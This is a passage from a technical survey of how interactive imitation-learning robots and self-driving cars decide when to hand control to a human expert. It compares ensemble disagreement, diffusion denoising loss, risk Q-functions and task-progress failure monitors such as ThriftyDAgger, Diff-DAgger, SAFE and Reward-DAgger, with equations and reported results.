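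### Sorting the unsafe states

SafeDAgger's classifier puts a badly misjudged hairpin and a slightly late lane change in the same category. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2020) introduces Selective SafeDAgger, which sorts states into several classes and requests help mostly in those where the current policy is weak. The expert can then spend less time on, for example, gentle bends that the car already handles tolerably. In simulation, the method performed better than SafeDAgger with the same number of expert samples.

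### Scoring the proposed action

In AIM (adaptive intervention mechanism), Cai and colleagues train a network to predict the expert's overrides. AIM gives a score $Q(s, a)$ to each action $a$ that the learner proposes in state $s$. In 2016, Zhang and Cho had already suggested scoring the state and action together.

Training uses the states in which the expert has supplied an action. The expert's own action $a_h$ gets a target score of −1. The learner's current action $a_r$ gets a target of +1 if its squared distance from $a_h$ is greater than a tolerance ε, and no target otherwise. With $f = 1$ when the distance exceeds the tolerance and 0 when it doesn't, the loss is

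$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a_h)+1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f(a_r,a_h)\,(Q(s,a_r)-1)^2\big].$$

Suppose the expert steered 0.3 in some state, the learner proposes 0.1, and ε is 0.01. The squared distance is 0.04, which exceeds ε, so training pushes the score for 0.1 towards +1. A few updates later, the learner proposes 0.29 in the same state. This is within the tolerance and close to the expert's 0.3, which has a target of −1, so its score should be low. The gate can therefore trigger fewer requests for help as the learner improves, even in states where it once needed a lot.

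A second loss term accounts for future overrides by pulling each action's score towards 0.99 times the highest score in the next state. If an override looks certain ten steps from now, an action that leads there can already score about 0.9. This term also spreads scores to states where the expert has never intervened.

The car asks the expert to take over when its proposed action scores above the 95th percentile of scores over states the learner has visited. Control returns to the learner once its action is within ε of the expert's, where ε is the average squared distance on the expert's data. Because the percentile moves with the scores, it isn't obvious why requests should stop instead of settling at a steady rate. They did stop in a demonstration on a simple road with traffic cones and a roadblock, where the car made none after 4,000 steps.

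Without the second term, which looks ahead, AIM's success rate in the driving test fell from 82% to 57%, about the same as EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. Predicting immediate disagreements apparently worked no better here than the rival signals, and most of AIM's advantage came from predicting later ones.

AIM's gain in the driving task came from how much the learner got from each step, not from calling the expert less often overall. Cai and colleagues report fewer interventions than with ThriftyDAgger during the first 4,000 steps, but over the whole run the expert supplied 24% of the steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger. In the grid-navigation task, AIM did save expert time, reaching 63% success with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

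Cai and colleagues trained policies from scratch on the expert steps that AIM had requested. These policies did about as well as ones trained on data from a method in which the simulated expert watched constantly. So AIM requested help in informative states, at least with this expert.

That qualification is serious because AIM's training targets are based on the same kind of fixed rule that decided when the simulated expert intervened. A person might ignore a large difference on an empty road and react to a tiny one beside a barrier. AIM has no direct way to learn this distinction, because its targets depend on the size of the difference and not on what would happen next if the learner kept control.

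## Does disagreement within an ensemble reveal unfamiliar situations?

A gate that predicts disagreement with the expert learns from states where the expert has already supplied an action. It has the least relevant training data in new kinds of situations, where the learner is also most likely to make mistakes. Ensemble disagreement, the spread of the actions that several copies of the policy output, is meant to detect these situations.

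### Why the copies spread apart

Suppose five networks learn to steer from the same driver's recordings. Each starts from different random parameters and trains on its own random resample of the images, which repeats some and omits others. On an ordinary bend, all five output nearly the same steering angle because each has trained on hundreds of similar images with similar angles. At the entrance to a car park that appears in none of the recordings, the networks have no training labels to make them agree, so their outputs depend largely on their random starting parameters and the particular images each received.

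The usual measure of disagreement is the variance of the proposals $a_1, \dots, a_5$ around their mean $\bar a$:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(a_i - \bar a)^2.$$

Suppose the copies output 0.15, 0.16, 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19 on the bend, with negative values again meaning left. The mean is 0.17 and the variance is 0.0002. If they output −0.20, 0.00, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35 at the car park, the mean is 0.10 and the variance is 0.037, 185 times as large. With a variance threshold of 0.01, the learner would steer round the bend and the expert would take over at the car park.

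The copies are not guaranteed to differ in unfamiliar states, and a later section covers cases where they agree on a wrong action. Menda and colleagues tested whether disagreement reveals unfamiliarity by fitting a wavy curve from only eight points. They compared several methods with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows by design with distance from the data. Ten plain networks gave an uncertainty band that looked much like the Gaussian process's, with far less training than the alternatives. Menda and colleagues judged the match by eye on a problem with one input, so the result is weak evidence that disagreement works for camera images.

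### EnsembleDAgger's two conditions

EnsembleDAgger lets the learner act only if two conditions hold at once:

$$\|\bar a - a_H\|^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2 \le \chi.$$

The first condition is SafeDAgger's bound on the discrepancy between the expert's action $a_H$ and the learner's action, which here is the ensemble's mean. The second is a bound on the variance, which Menda and colleagues call doubt. If either condition fails, the expert acts.

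The reason for the second condition is that experts usually avoid danger, so states unlike those in the expert's data are more likely to be close to a failure. Doubt can therefore substitute for a direct measure of danger, which is unavailable. Ideally, the permitted discrepancy would shrink smoothly as doubt rises, but Menda and colleagues used two fixed limits because such limits are easier to interpret. Menda and colleagues also assume that the expert mainly acts in one way in each state.

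The discrepancy test needs the expert's action at every step. Skipping the test when the doubt is already too high would not save queries, because the expert then has to choose an action anyway, although Menda and colleagues suggest that it could. Their training procedure also labels every visited state, and they say that reducing queries is not their aim. EnsembleDAgger as published therefore limits danger during training but does little to reduce labelling. To save the expert's time, a gate has to use doubt alone, and later papers usually mean this version when they list "EnsembleDAgger" as a baseline.

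Doubt alone did well in the experiments. In the pendulum test from the previous section, Menda and colleagues adjusted both thresholds so that each rule let the learner act in the same fraction of all possible states. The doubt rule concentrated the permitted states around the labelled ones, while the discrepancy rule scattered them. Under the doubt rule, the learner would therefore control the pendulum until it reached the edge of the familiar states, where the expert would take over. The learner trained this way could balance the pendulum from many more starting positions.

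They then used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with five networks and an expert trained by reinforcement learning. They tested five settings of each threshold, 100 times each. HalfCheetah has no real failure states, so "safer" here means a higher running score. For any given loss in the combined score of expert and learner during training, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Using both conditions together necessarily made training safer, because it gave the learner fewer chances to act. It improved the learner itself only slightly, at one setting.

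### One network instead of five

Every extra copy of the policy adds to the computation needed for training and running it. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) had earlier tried to get the same information from one network in *DropoutDAgger*. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, 5% of them in their HalfCheetah test. Running the network repeatedly on the same observation, with different units off each time, gives a spread of proposed actions. The learner may act if a large enough share of these actions, 60% in that test, fall within a distance τ of the expert's action.

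This rule also needs the expert's action at every step. In HalfCheetah, the learner improved about as fast as with other DAgger variants, while the combined expert and learner maintained the expert's score. When Menda and colleagues added noise to the learner's observations, the combined score dropped under DAgger and SafeDAgger's discrepancy rule but not under DropoutDAgger. DropoutDAgger also did best in a second test, where a simulated car had to leave a room using laser range measurements.

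Researchers still use dropout. *VR-DAgger* (2026) uses it after each failed attempt to find the three most uncertain moments, then shows a person short clips of them to correct. This saves the person from watching whole attempts, but it doesn't help a robot that needs someone to take over while it is moving.

### Two ways round an obstacle

Suppose a large box lies in the middle of a wide lane, and half the recorded drivers passed it on the left and half on the right. Three copies of the policy steer −0.4 and two steer 0.4. The variance is 0.154, about four times the figure for the unfamiliar car park, although every copy has learned a good way past the box.

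This example works only if the policy can represent both routes. A plain network trained to minimise squared error tends to average the demonstrations, so all five copies might steer close to 0, straight at the box, with hardly any disagreement. EnsembleDAgger assumes that the expert mainly acts in one way, which rules out both problems in theory, but people demonstrating a task often act in more than one way.

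In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) demonstrated the first problem with a simulated point that could travel round a circle in either direction. Disagreement between copies distinguished ordinary stretches of the path from unfamiliar areas, but it gave a false warning at the fork, where the copies chose different directions. This happens because variance mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more demonstrations reduce it. They won't remove aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the task or data, such as drivers choosing different sides.

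Disagreement can also be too low to warn of danger. If a car squeezes through a narrow gateway on every recorded drive, the copies have plenty of examples and agree closely, yet an error of ten centimetres scrapes the paint. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity is a poor proxy for safety at such bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to danger. ThriftyDAgger keeps ensemble variance as its novelty signal and adds a separate estimate of risk, which the next section explains.

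### Using the policy's own training loss

Diff-DAgger avoids the false warning at forks by testing whether a proposed action looks like the training data, regardless of what other copies of the policy would do. It uses a diffusion policy, which produces actions by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. During training, the program adds noise to recorded actions and the network learns to remove it. The denoising loss measures the network's error in removing that noise.

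1. The policy proposes a short sequence of actions.
2. The gate makes 512 copies of the proposal, adds a different random amount of noise to each, and runs the network on them.
3. It averages the denoising losses and compares the result with the losses on the training data.
4. If the average is above a set quantile of the training losses, usually the 99th percentile, for one or two decisions in a row, the expert takes over and finishes the task.

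At a fork, the denoising loss should be low whichever route the robot chooses, because the network learned to denoise both. In an unfamiliar state, the network tends to denoise even its own proposal poorly, so the loss tends to be higher.

To test how well the gate predicts failure, Lee and colleagues trained policies that succeeded about half the time, ran each for 100 simulated attempts without help, and recorded whether the gate would have called the expert. The ensemble baseline used five diffusion policies with the same architecture.

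| Task | Diff-DAgger: failures flagged | Diff-DAgger: successes left alone | Ensemble: failures flagged | Ensemble: successes left alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 77% | 81% | 31% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, one expert | 83% | 92% | 100% | 11% |
| Pushing the block, two experts | 100% | 52% | 29% | 90% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 82% | 22% | 27% |

In one pushing task, a single expert preferred to turn the block anticlockwise. The other task added a second expert who preferred clockwise. The ensemble requested help in nearly every attempt with one expert but missed most of the failures with two. Lee and colleagues suggest that disagreement over direction was already present throughout the two-expert training data, so a threshold set from those data was too high for real trouble to exceed. Several valid ways of acting can therefore cause either false alarms,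 as at the fork, or missed failures, depending on how the threshold is set. Diff-DAgger caught every failure in the two-expert task but also flagged about half the attempts that would have succeeded.

The better requests also led to better policies. After training on equal numbers of demonstrations from camera images, Diff-DAgger's policy plugged in the charger in 84% of simulated attempts, compared with 49% for behaviour cloning and 37% for the ensemble method. On the pushing task with two experts, the figures were 79%, 71% and 59%. In both tasks, the ensemble method did worse than behaviour cloning, which has no gate. On a real robot, Diff-DAgger succeeded in 80% of attempts at stacking and 95% at loading bread into a toaster, compared with 60% and 80% for behaviour cloning. These real-robot tests had only 20 attempts per policy and no other baseline. A later section on expert time covers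 a 2026 re-test.

A round of training Diff-DAgger on the pushing task took 0.54 hours, 7.8 times less than with the five-policy ensemble. Choosing and checking an action was 3.8 times faster. Nearly all of this saving comes from having one policy instead of five. Diff-DAgger must need more computation than a plain diffusion policy, since it runs a batch of 512 noisy proposals at every decision, but Lee and colleagues didn't time the two against each other.

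### When a fork is a good reason to ask

A robot may have learned to open any of three drawers but not been told which one the user wants. It isn't missing any knowledge in the sense above, but it should still ask. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) presents a score for diffusion policies that is designed to be high when several distinct actions are plausible.

The gate samples many positions close to the robot's gripper and runs the policy's denoising network once on each. Every output is an arrow pointing towards where the policy would like the gripper to go. The gate then sorts the arrows into groups by fitting mixtures of normal distributions with different numbers of groups and keeping the best fit. The score is

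$$\text{uncertainty} = D + \alpha V,$$

where $D$ is the average of one minus the cosine of the angle between each pair of groups, $V$ is the variance within the groups, and α is a small constant. If two groups point in opposite directions, $D$ is 2. At right angles it is 1, and if they nearly coincide it is close to 0. With a single group only the variance counts.

He and colleagues first tried the plain variance of the policy's outputs, but it failed. When the robot stacked one cup inside another, the variance was highest during the easy approach to the first cup and low when the robot was failing to insert it. During insertion, the outputs formed two groups with little variation within each.

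The expert takes over for four steps whenever the score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on held-out data, and takes over again if the score is still too high afterwards. He and colleagues measured how many human steps each method needed to succeed on every attempt.

| Simulated task | He and colleagues | Diff-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Average full attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lifting objects not in the training data | 16.9 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 76.6 |
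| Stacking cups | 5.4 | 32.0 | 21.2 | 147.8 |
| Opening the requested drawer | 8.0 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 114.8 |

In the cup task, the policy never succeeded alone, but one or two short requests for help per attempt were enough. In the drawer task, the operator steered the gripper towards the right drawer and the robot did the rest. On four real tasks, the operator supplied between 6.5 and 8.4 steps per attempt, about 8% of the total. The score was also useful for selecting training data. Fine-tuning on 80 human steps raised success at lifting unfamiliar real objects from 16% to 63%, while 132 steps of complete demonstrations raised it only to 31%.

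The comparison with ThriftyDAgger reflects more than the difference in gates, though. ThriftyDAgger's policy was weaker on its own, so its threshold had to be lower to reach 100% success. The drawer task also favours a score that responds to forks. With the box in the road, where either side will do, the same score would trigger unnecessary requests to the driver. The robot should ask at a fork only if the person cares which way it goes, and neither the denoising loss nor the arrows contain that information.

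"Free" in the title means the method needs no additional trained model. The gate still runs the network on many sampled positions and fits several mixtures at each decision. He and colleagues call this overhead minimal but give no timings.

### Signals for large pretrained policies

Training five VLAs from scratch would be absurdly expensive. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, instead fine-tune one pretrained model twice on differently shuffled data. Their models generate actions by flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network repeatedly predicts a velocity that moves random noise towards an action. The gate follows one copy's path from noise to action in ten steps and checks what velocity the other copy would give at each point:

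$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s=0,\,0.1,\dots,0.9}\frac{s}{1-s}\,\|v^1_s - v^2_s\|^2.$$

The score averages this over several random starts and both orders of the two copies. The weight $s/(1-s)$ rises from 0 at the first step to 9 at the last, so disagreements near the finished action count most. If both copies have learned both ways round the box, their velocities match at every point and the score stays low. Comparing finished actions from separate random starts, however, would still show a large difference.

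Römer and colleagues compared the two measures on three large models by correlating uncertainty with failure across ten simulated household tasks. A perfect ranking would score 1. The distance between finished actions scored 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12 on the three models, and the velocity measure scored 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44.

The velocity measure detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 72% across simulated and real tests, 8 percentage points above the best rival. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. The second share was 81%, which implies that the first was about 63%. Two detectors that looked only for unfamiliar images raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful attempts, because large models often succeed in scenes that are new to them. The velocity measure's rate of 19% is lower, but still far above the roughly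 3% that *RESCUE* found tolerable when each alarm means starting over.

On the real robot, two copies gave 73% balanced accuracy and added 89 milliseconds to each decision, making it about 50% longer than with the policy alone. Four copies raised accuracy to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. Using a single model with randomly perturbed weights instead of a second copy gave 68% and added 29 milliseconds.

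Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, dispense with the second copy. They take the internal features that one trained VLA computes for an observation and measure how well the features of its training observations cover them. The measure is the variance of a Gaussian process, and a case with one training observation shows how it behaves. Let $k$ be the similarity between the new observation and the training one, from 0 to 1. The uncertainty is then

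$$u = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1 + \lambda},$$

with λ = 0.001 in one version. It is about 0.001 for an identical observation, 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5, and 1 for something completely different. With many training observations, the formula uses a matrix of all their similarities, which takes well under a second to prepare for about 1,500 of them. The actions play no part, so drivers who pass a box on different sides don't raise the score.

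Keller and colleagues tested this on SmolVLA, a relatively small VLA, with the same ten household tasks. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time, compared with 38.8 for the velocity measure. The correlation with failure was 0.77, against 0.75 for the velocity measure in the same experiment. Separate scores for each input can also show what is unfamiliar. When the researchers reworded an instruction, the instruction score detected the change every time, while the scores for the two cameras did no better than chance. An expert who is asked to take over could use these separate scores to find the problem faster.

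One experiment simulated calls to an expert by handing the most uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect hindsight scores 1, the two versions of the proposed method scored 0.50 and 0.51, and the velocity measure scored 0.48. Simply counting the demonstrations for each task scored 0.52. The policy initially had no demonstrations for seven of the ten tasks, so a method could score well mostly by recognising those tasks.

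A gate on a working robot usually has to decide when to ask during a single task, and the scores were much weaker at this. When Keller and colleagues ranked situations only against others from the same task, after the policy had received more demonstrations, the best score reached 0.11 and the velocity measure 0.07. This was partly because the policy often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next from the same starting position. Such differences made up about 44% of the variation in outcomes, and no score computed from the first observation could have predicted them. A gate that keeps checking as the robot moves may do better, since it can react to problems that arise later, such as a slipping grasp or a missed edge.

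## Can the robot foresee that it will fail at the task?

Novelty and action discrepancy can both be low at a bottleneck like the narrow gateway in the previous section. Threading a ring over a peg is another bottleneck, since a ring that is a few millimetres off jams against the peg. A gate that estimates the robot's chance of failing at the task could still call the expert at these points.

### ThriftyDAgger's measure of risk

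Hoque and colleagues train a separate network, called a Q-function, to estimate the chance that the robot reaches its goal if it takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then follows its own policy. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of goal states, such as those with the ring over the peg, and let $\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{G}}(s)$ be 1 in a goal state and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{G}}(s_{t'})\Big].$$

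The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes a later success count for less. An attempt ends when the robot reaches the goal, so at most one term in the sum is above zero. Q is therefore the probability of success, multiplied by γ for each step the robot still needs.

The network learns Q by working backwards from successes. For each recorded step, training reduces the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - y_t\big)^2, \qquad y_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_t \in \mathcal{G},\\ \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a'_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

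where $a'_{t+1}$ is the action the learner would choose in the next state. Goal states have a target of 1, so the states one step earlier come to have a value of γ, the states before those γ², and so on. If the robot never succeeds from some state, there is no 1 to work back from and the value should sink towards 0. The target uses the learner's next action even when the expert made the recorded move, so Q describes what would happen with the robot in control. The risk is simply

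$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a).$$

The robot asks the expert to take over if the risk of its proposed action or the novelty of the state exceeds a threshold. The novelty test is necessary because Q is reliable only near the states it was trained on. The next section explains how ThriftyDAgger sets the thresholds, and a later one describes a similar estimate, used for robot fleets, of the chance of violating a safety constraint.

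Training Q also requires data from the robot acting alone, including its failures. In the simulated ring-and-peg task, the robot made 10 unaided attempts after every 2,000 steps of training. In a second task, a real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs, and it made 5 unaided attempts every 500 steps. Failures in the cable task are harmless, but collecting such data with a car on a public road would be unsafe.

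### How the discount mixes distance with danger

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot is certain to succeed but needs 50 more steps. Q is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and the risk is 0.39. A robot five steps from the goal with a 36% chance of failing also gets a risk of 0.39. A gate with this discount could therefore call the expert at the start of a long, easy task and leave the robot in control near the end of a dangerous one.

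Hoque and colleagues used a discount of 0.9999, which almost removes the problem. Fifty steps add only 0.005 to the risk. The ring task allowed at most 175 steps and the cable task 100, so distance could add no more than about 0.017 and 0.010. These amounts are trivial for a policy that fails a quarter of the time, but they could matter for a very reliable one, because ThriftyDAgger's threshold is relative to the risks the robot has already encountered. If the true chance of failure were below 1% almost everywhere, the states with the highest risk might just be the ones farthest from the goal.

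A discount so close to 1 also makes some errors slow to correct. Suppose the ring is wedged and nothing the robot does moves it, so the next state is the same as this one. If the network wrongly gives Q = 0.9, the target is 0.9999 × 0.9 = 0.89991. The target is only 0.00009 below the estimate, so training barely lowers the estimate. With a discount of 0.99, the gap would be 100 times larger. The network may still get such states right by generalising from others, and Hoque and colleagues note that Q only has to separate risky states from the rest.

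High-risk states in the experiments included a ring wedged against the side of the peg and a cable close to all four obstacles. But one comparison suggests that the risk test misses many failures when used alone. Hoque and colleagues trained one version of ThriftyDAgger with only the risk test and another with only the novelty test. Both policies succeeded in 49 of 100 unaided attempts at the ring task, so they are easy to compare. When the gate could call a person, the risk-only version succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts and made 12 requests, while the novelty-only version succeeded in 18 of 20 and made 30 requests. Twenty attempts is a small sample, and a looser threshold might have helped the risk-only version. The full method, whose policy was also better unaided, succeeded in all 20.

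### Monitors trained on failures

Another approach is to train a monitor on whole attempts labeled as successes or failures. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe an early example from 2024 by Huihan Liu and colleagues. One network compresses the robot's observations into short codes. An LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, then uses the codes to classify the situation as failing or not. Someone has to collect failed attempts before the monitor can be trained.

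*SAFE* (2025), which is unrelated to SafeDAgger, applies this idea to VLAs. It reads the features in the model's last layer, just before the model turns them into an action. In one version, a small network converts the features into a number between 0 and 1 at each step and adds it to a running total. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit that changes during the attempt. This takes less than a millisecond per step.

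SAFE trains on successful and failed attempts at several tasks. Each attempt needs only one label, and the time of failure doesn't have to be marked. For the real-robot test, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures at each of 13 tasks. To work on a task for which it has no examples, the monitor relies on failures having similar features across tasks.

### Monitors trained only on success

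Xu and colleagues train their monitor, logpZO, only on successful demonstrations because failures are hard to collect and there are too many kinds to list. Its inputs are camera features and the robot's own state. A flow-matching network learns to turn observations from the demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. A new observation's score is the squared distance of the network's output from zero, which should be small for familiar observations and larger for unfamiliar ones.

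SAFE's experiments include a version of logpZO. The figures below are the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | Simulation, trained tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, trained tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAFE | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
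| Distance to stored successes and failures | 80.9 | 69.6 | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| logpZO, adapted | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |

On trained tasks in simulation, measuring how close the features are to those of past successes and failures works almost as well as SAFE. SAFE's advantage is clearer on new tasks, but its score of 64.2 on the real robot is weak. The false-alarm rate was also hard to control on new tasks, and in three of five test settings, successful attempts set off SAFE's alarm more often than the nominal rate. The adapted logpZO differs slightly from the original because it takes the VLA's features as input and uses failed attempts as well as successful ones.

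Xu and colleagues tested nine kinds of score on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The best score in each case averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages overstate performance because the best score was chosen separately for each case. logpZO was the most consistent, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation. It was also among the three fastest in 7 of 8 comparisons of detection time, and on average it raised the alarm before a successful attempt would have finished.

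Monitors trained only on successful attempts raise false alarms in unfamiliar situations, as novelty gates do. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, which made the robot fail more often but not always. When they kept the alarm thresholds from ordinary attempts, most of the monitors did worse under the new conditions, and some flagged nearly every attempt, including the successful ones.

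Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to avoid these false alarms by requiring two signs of trouble at once. Their monitor, FIPER, also needs only a small set of successful attempts. It measures unfamiliarity with two networks, one with random, frozen parameters and another that learns to copy the first one's output on observations from successful attempts. The copy is accurate for familiar observations and tends to be poor for unfamiliar ones, so FIPER uses the difference between the two outputs as its first score.

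The second score is the entropy of the robot's possible actions, which is high when they scatter over many different values. FIPER samples a batch of action sequences from the policy and sorts the values for each future step into bins. Suppose half the samples steer −0.4 and half 0.4, because the robot can pass a box on either side. They fill two bins equally, which gives an entropy of 1 bit and a variance of 0.16. If the samples instead spread evenly over −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the entropy is about 2.3 bits but the variance is only 0.02. The robot is indecisive in this second case, so entropy is the better measure of its uncertainty here.

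FIPER adds up each score over a short recent window and raises the alarm only if both totals are too high. Römer and colleagues report that, across five simulated and real environments, it was more accurate and raised the alarm earlier than the methods they compared it with. Because both totals must be high, a low total for one score can block a correct warning from the other. For example, a robot may waver between actions at a familiar bottleneck without setting off the alarm, because nothing looks unusual until the ring has jammed.

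### Watching the task instead of the policy

A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for example by reaching again and again for a cup slightly out of its grasp. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) separates such failures of progress from erratic ones, in which the robot's planned actions keep changing. It detects erratic behaviour with a statistical test on the actions, and lack of progress with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input.

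The test on the actions was slow. On one simulated task, it took an average of 352 steps to raise the alarm, although a successful attempt lasted only 151. When Xu and colleagues replaced its constant threshold with one that varied during the attempt, the average fell to 119 steps. A late alarm can therefore result from the threshold rather than the signal.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) bases its gate entirely on task progress. It uses Robometer-4B, a general reward model that takes the written instruction and the camera images so far and estimates task completion on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so it can stay the same when the policy changes.

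The gate looks for a sudden drop in progress over a short window and a lack of progress over a long one. It measures the trend in each window by Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the estimates by their ranks and correlates these with time. A steady rise gives 1, a steady fall gives −1, and no trend gives about 0. With $\rho^s_t$ and $\rho^l_t$ for the correlations in the short and long windows, and $\Delta_t$ for the fall from the highest estimate in the short window to the current one, the expert takes over if

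$$\big(\rho^s_t < \tau_s \ \text{and}\ \Delta_t \ge \delta_{\min}\big) \quad\text{or}\quad \rho^l_t < \tau_l.$$

For training, Li and colleagues set the short window to 75 steps and the long one to 225, which are just under 4 seconds and just over 11 seconds in simulation. The thresholds are $\tau_s = -0.9$, $\delta_{\min} = 0.05$ and $\tau_l = 0$.

This example uses windows of only five estimates. If a cup slips and the estimates are 0.62, 0.61, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.40, the short-window correlation is −1 and the drop is 0.22, so the expert takes over. If the estimates fall in equal steps from 0.620 to 0.616, the correlation is again −1, but the drop is too small. In the long window, estimates of 0.50, 0.53, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.48 have a correlation of −0.5. This is below 0, so the robot counts as stuck and calls the expert. Because the correlation uses only ranks, it ignores the size of a change,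 so a robot whose estimates rise only from 0.500 to 0.504 has a correlation of 1 and never calls the expert.

### How well the progress gate works

Li and colleagues tested the gate on four tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They ran a diffusion policy 200 times on each task, used 50 attempts to train the monitors that needed training, and tested every method on the other 150. They compared Reward-DAgger with ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger, SAFE, logpZO and the gate from *Uncertainty Comes for Free*. Reward-DAgger had the highest peak balanced accuracy on every task, at least 96%.

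Detecting failures more accurately took longer. For each level of accuracy, the table gives the average time from the start of a failed attempt to the alarm, using the fastest settings that reached that level. An attempt could last up to 40 seconds, and a missed failure counts as 40 seconds.

| LIBERO task | 80% balanced accuracy | 90% | 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task 0 | 7.4 s | 9.0 s | 15.6 s |
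| Task 1 | 8.0 s | 10.4 s | 12.1 s |
| Task 4 | 8.2 s | 11.2 s | 15.1 s |
| Task 6 | 8.6 s | 13.9 s | 17.9 s |

These times include any part of the attempt that went well, because Li and colleagues found it too difficult to mark when each failure began. The delay after a failure starts is therefore unknown.

Both windows contributed. With only the short window, the gate never reached 95% on three of the four tasks. With only the long window, it reached 95% on all four, but was slower on three of them.

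The comparison favours Reward-DAgger in some ways. Li and colleagues used attempts with known outcomes to search 3,600 combinations of settings for Reward-DAgger, whereas each rival had one threshold with 43 possible values. But they tested the chosen settings on separate attempts, so Reward-DAgger's high accuracy isn't just overfitting. SAFE was designed to learn from many tasks, but had only 50 attempts at a single task to train on.

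The length of the attempts may also have helped. LIBERO stops an attempt as soon as it succeeds but lets a failing one run until time is up. *SAFE* warns that a monitor that only counted seconds could therefore separate successes from failures perfectly, so it cuts all attempts at a task to the same length before comparing scores. Li and colleagues appear to have used full-length attempts, which gives any gate more time to react to a failure than to raise a false alarm during a success. The early alarms in the table suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, but the difference in attempt length makes the 96% hard to compare with *SAFE*'s figures.

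### Using the same settings on a new task

A gate that needs hundreds of labelled attempts at every new task would save little effort, so Li and colleagues tuned the gate on one task and tested it on three others. The settings did not transfer reliably. Balanced accuracy was on average 1.6 to 7.7 percentage points lower than with settings tuned on the new task, depending on how much accuracy they were willing to trade for speed. In the worst case, the alarm came 53% later at the same accuracy.

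Tuning on three tasks together worked much better. Li and colleagues considered only settings within 2 points of the best accuracy on each of the three, and chose the one with the earliest average alarm. On the fourth task, balanced accuracy was unchanged on average and the alarm came about 7% later. But one setting tuned on three tasks lost 11 points on a task not used in the tuning.

They tuned the final setting on four tasks. Compared with settings tuned specifically for two further tasks, its balanced accuracy was 1.3 points lower on one and 0.4 points higher on the other, and its alarms came 2% to 3% later. They then used this setting unchanged on a real robot, and the policies generally improved, as a later section on expert time describes. A different reward model, RynnValue-4B, gave similar detection results on the two simulated tasks where they tried it.

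### Predicting a failure or noticing one

Predicting a failure means raising the alarm while the expert can still prevent it. Detection only requires noticing that the failure has begun, so an alarm that sounds when a glass hits the floor is accurate but too late to be useful. Papers often blur this difference by measuring alarm times from the start of the attempt or comparing them with the length of a successful attempt.

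logpZO mostly detects. In the examples that Xu and colleagues show, its score jumps as a part slips from the gripper, as two arms drop a hammer, or as a fold in the towel fails. This is early enough if the robot can pick the part up again. ThriftyDAgger's risk is a prediction by definition, but a high value for a ring that is already wedged is closer to detection.

The evidence that SAFE can foresee failure is mixed. People watched videos of the failed attempts and marked when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised the alarm before the point they marked, and with one VLA in simulation it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Hardly anything can have gone wrong by then, so SAFE was probably recognising tasks or starting positions in which the policy often fails. This could be useful for deciding whether to start a task, but is little help in deciding when to take over during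 one. In the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

When the robot froze or kept missing its grasp, people also waited a few seconds or several tries before marking the failure. An alarm can therefore come before the marked time but after the trouble is visible.

*ActProbe* (2026) reports that SAFE raises the alarm only when the failure happens. ActProbe's monitor uses only the action sequences that the policy sends to the robot, which it converts into a probability of failure at each step. It raised alarms before the failures were recognisable by eye, and on new tasks it was better than competing methods at separating failures from successes early on. Hesitation and drifting off course may show up in the planned actions before they have any visible effect.

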